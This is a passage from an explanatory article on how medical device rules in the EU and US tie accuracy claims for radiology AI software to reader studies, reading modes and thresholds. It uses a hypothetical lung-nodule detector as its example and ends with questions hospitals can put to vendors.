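Manufacturers can also make claims through names and pictures. Article 7 of the MDR bans text, names, trademarks, pictures and other signs that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. This includes suggesting a use outside the intended purpose for which the device was assessed. A green tick on every scan without circles could suggest that NoduleMark has cleared the scan. A brochure photograph of a radiographer reading alone could suggest that the device is meant for radiographers working alone, even though the manufacturer never tested it with them.

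The same limits apply to claims written for experts. In Norway, which also applies the MDR, the rules for advertising devices are the same for health professionals and the public, unlike those for medicines, according to the regulator's page *Advertising for medical devices*.

### How a change in use breaks the link

If a different group of users worked with the software, its own 92% would not change, but the radiologists' 86% would no longer apply. Changing the threshold affects both figures. If a hospital lowered it, NoduleMark might find 96 of the 100 nodules but mark something on 40 of the 100 clear scans. The manufacturer could get these standalone figures by rescoring the stored cases, but not the assisted figures, because the radiologists in the study never saw the extra circles. If clinicians can choose the threshold, the FDA recommends reporting standalone performance for each setting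 or for the range of possible settings.

The breakdown of the 86 nodules also gives a rough idea of what a new reading mode could do, assuming radiologists still accept 84 of the 92 correct circles.

| Reading mode | Circled nodules found | Uncircled nodules found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as first reader | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Concurrent reading | 84 | 2 | 86 |
| Second reading | 84 | 4 | 88 |

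With the software as first reader, radiologists never see the nodules it doesn't circle. In second reading, they keep the four they find before the circles appear. These are projections, because radiologists may also search differently in each mode, but they show why a result from one mode can't be assumed to hold in another. Second reading would also rule out the claim that the software shortens reading time.

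The FDA therefore recommends a sequential study for second reading and separate sessions for concurrent reading. Vara's certificate raises a similar problem because it covers autonomous triage, which Vara's large German study did not test.

A study's comparator can go out of date. Antonissen and colleagues report that Germany's 2024 rules for lung cancer screening require computer-assisted detection and volume measurement for every screening scan. A German clinic that already uses another product would learn little from a comparison with unaided radiologists, because it needs to know whether NoduleMark is better than its current software.

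Three groups of users, three reading modes and three thresholds make 27 combinations, but a manufacturer doesn't have to test them all. It can restrict the intended purpose to the combinations it has tested. It could also argue that a result for one combination applies to another, for example by showing that a small threshold change adds very few circles. That argument would be much harder to make for a change from radiologists to radiographers.

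### What published studies of CE-marked products measure

Three reviews by overlapping research teams give the best public overview of the evidence behind these claims. They sort papers into six levels. Level 1 covers technical feasibility and potential clinical use, and level 2 covers standalone accuracy. Level 3 covers the software's effect on diagnosis, which studies typically measure by comparing radiologists with and without it. Levels 4 to 6 cover patient management, patient outcomes, and costs and benefits to society.

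The review by van Leeuwen and colleagues included products on the market in April 2020. Antonissen and colleagues updated it in 2025 with products and papers up to March 2023. The 2026 review covered lung nodule software available in January 2025.

| | 2020 review | 2025 review | 2026 lung review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 | 16 |
| Products with at least one paper | 36% | 66% | 63% |
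| Papers sorted by level | 237 | 421 | 60 |
| Papers at level 1 | 27% | 30% | 22% |
| Papers at level 2 | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Papers at levels 3–6 | 27% | 24% | 25% at level 3, one paper at level 4 |
| Products with evidence at levels 3–6 | 18% | 31% | 50% |

The percentages for papers add up to more than 100 because a paper can count at several levels. The 2025 review also gives lower figures for the 2020 papers: 23% at level 1 and 22% at levels 3 to 6. Whichever figures are right, the share of papers at the higher levels has hardly changed.

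The lung review found 42 papers on the accuracy of the algorithm alone and 15 on how the software affected readers' diagnoses. Only one paper examined treatment or follow-up decisions, and none examined patient outcomes or costs. A manufacturer of one of these products would therefore have no published study to support a claim that the product reduces deaths from lung cancer.

The evidence looks stronger when counted by product instead of by paper. Eight of the 16 lung products had at least one study at level 3 or above, two had nothing higher than standalone accuracy, and six had no papers. Evidence also tends to accumulate after a product goes on sale. Among 85 products in both broader reviews, the share with evidence at levels 3 to 6 rose from 20% to 43%. This is encouraging for buyers of older products, but it means many hospitals bought them before anyone had published such a study.

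A level 3 study may not support the claim on the label, because the reviewers sorted papers by what they measured and did not check whether the readers, threshold and reading mode matched the intended purpose. Only 24 of the 60 lung papers tested the software on screening data, and only four assessed it prospectively. A single paper may also cover very little of what a product does. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists three publications for Annalise Enterprise CXR, which checks chest X-rays for 124 findings.

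Published papers also leave out some of the evidence that notified bodies see, because the technical files are confidential. A product with no papers may have a good reader study in its file. According to the lung review, Eudamed, the EU's device register, was still incomplete and lacked details of how manufacturers had validated their products. The reviews are therefore good evidence of what a hospital can check for itself, but weak evidence of what manufacturers have tested. The published record may also be too favourable, since the manufacturer was involved in more than half of the papers in both the 2025 and 2026 reviews.

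### How the US ties the study to the device type

The MDR does not specify which kind of study each kind of software needs. US regulations, published online in the official eCFR, come closer to doing so. Manufacturers of software that marks suspicious areas, assesses possible cancers or does both must demonstrate that the software improves readers' performance. For software that does both, the readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience.

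The manufacturer of triage software that only alerts clinicians to urgent scans must show that triage is effective, for example because clinicians review urgent scans sooner. It must also report the software's standalone accuracy, but it does not have to show that clinicians read scans more accurately. The software may not mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the queue.

Even for detection software, the FDA does not always expect a new reader study. US manufacturers usually have to show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In its guidance on these submissions, the FDA always recommends a standalone test. That test may be enough if it compares both devices directly on the same cases and shows that the new one is more sensitive without raising more false alarms, or raises fewer false alarms without being less sensitive. The new device's marks must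 also be reasonably consistent with the old one's. This is most likely when a manufacturer updates its own product.

If a direct comparison is impossible or the intended use changes, the manufacturer should expect to run a reader study, because the FDA considers the reader "an integral part of the diagnostic process" for such devices. NoduleMark would probably need a reader study for its first US submission, since the FDA's guidance on these studies covers detection software for lung CT.

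In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. The request was made in October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA answered that a patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software's mark is correct.

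The FDA also reported that, over several years, it had put on hold every eventually successful application for one type of detection or diagnosis software. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, although many of the manufacturers already had a similar product on the market. This is a good argument for outside review of the evidence, whichever study the manufacturer chooses.

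### What a buyer can ask for

A hospital has no right under the MDR to see the whole technical file, but it can make the purchase depend on answers. Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues (2021), in *To buy or not to buy*, provide guidelines for evaluating commercial AI in radiology. For a product like NoduleMark, the most useful requests are:

- The full intended purpose, including the users, the reading mode and the types of nodule.
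- The certificate, with its risk class and the law that applies. Six of the 16 lung products still had certification under the older Medical Device Directive, two of them in class I, where manufacturers certified their own products. Products like these must move to the MDR by December 2028 to stay on sale.
- Standalone sensitivity and false marks per scan for the version and threshold that the hospital will install.
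- The assisted and unaided results from a reader study, separately for each group of users, with false alarms and the cases that the software got wrong.
- A written undertaking to report changes to the software or threshold, with new test results.

If the product is also sold in the US, the buyer can look it up in the FDA's public database. This would have been possible for 51 of the 100 products in the 2020 review. The buyer should check that the US version has the same intended use and threshold, because otherwise its results may not apply to the EU version.

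The hospital can then run NoduleMark on its own stored scans. A hundred confirmed nodules would reveal a large drop in sensitivity, say from 92% to 75%, but not a small one. The hospital would still need a baseline of its radiologists' unaided reading to find out whether they benefit from the software.
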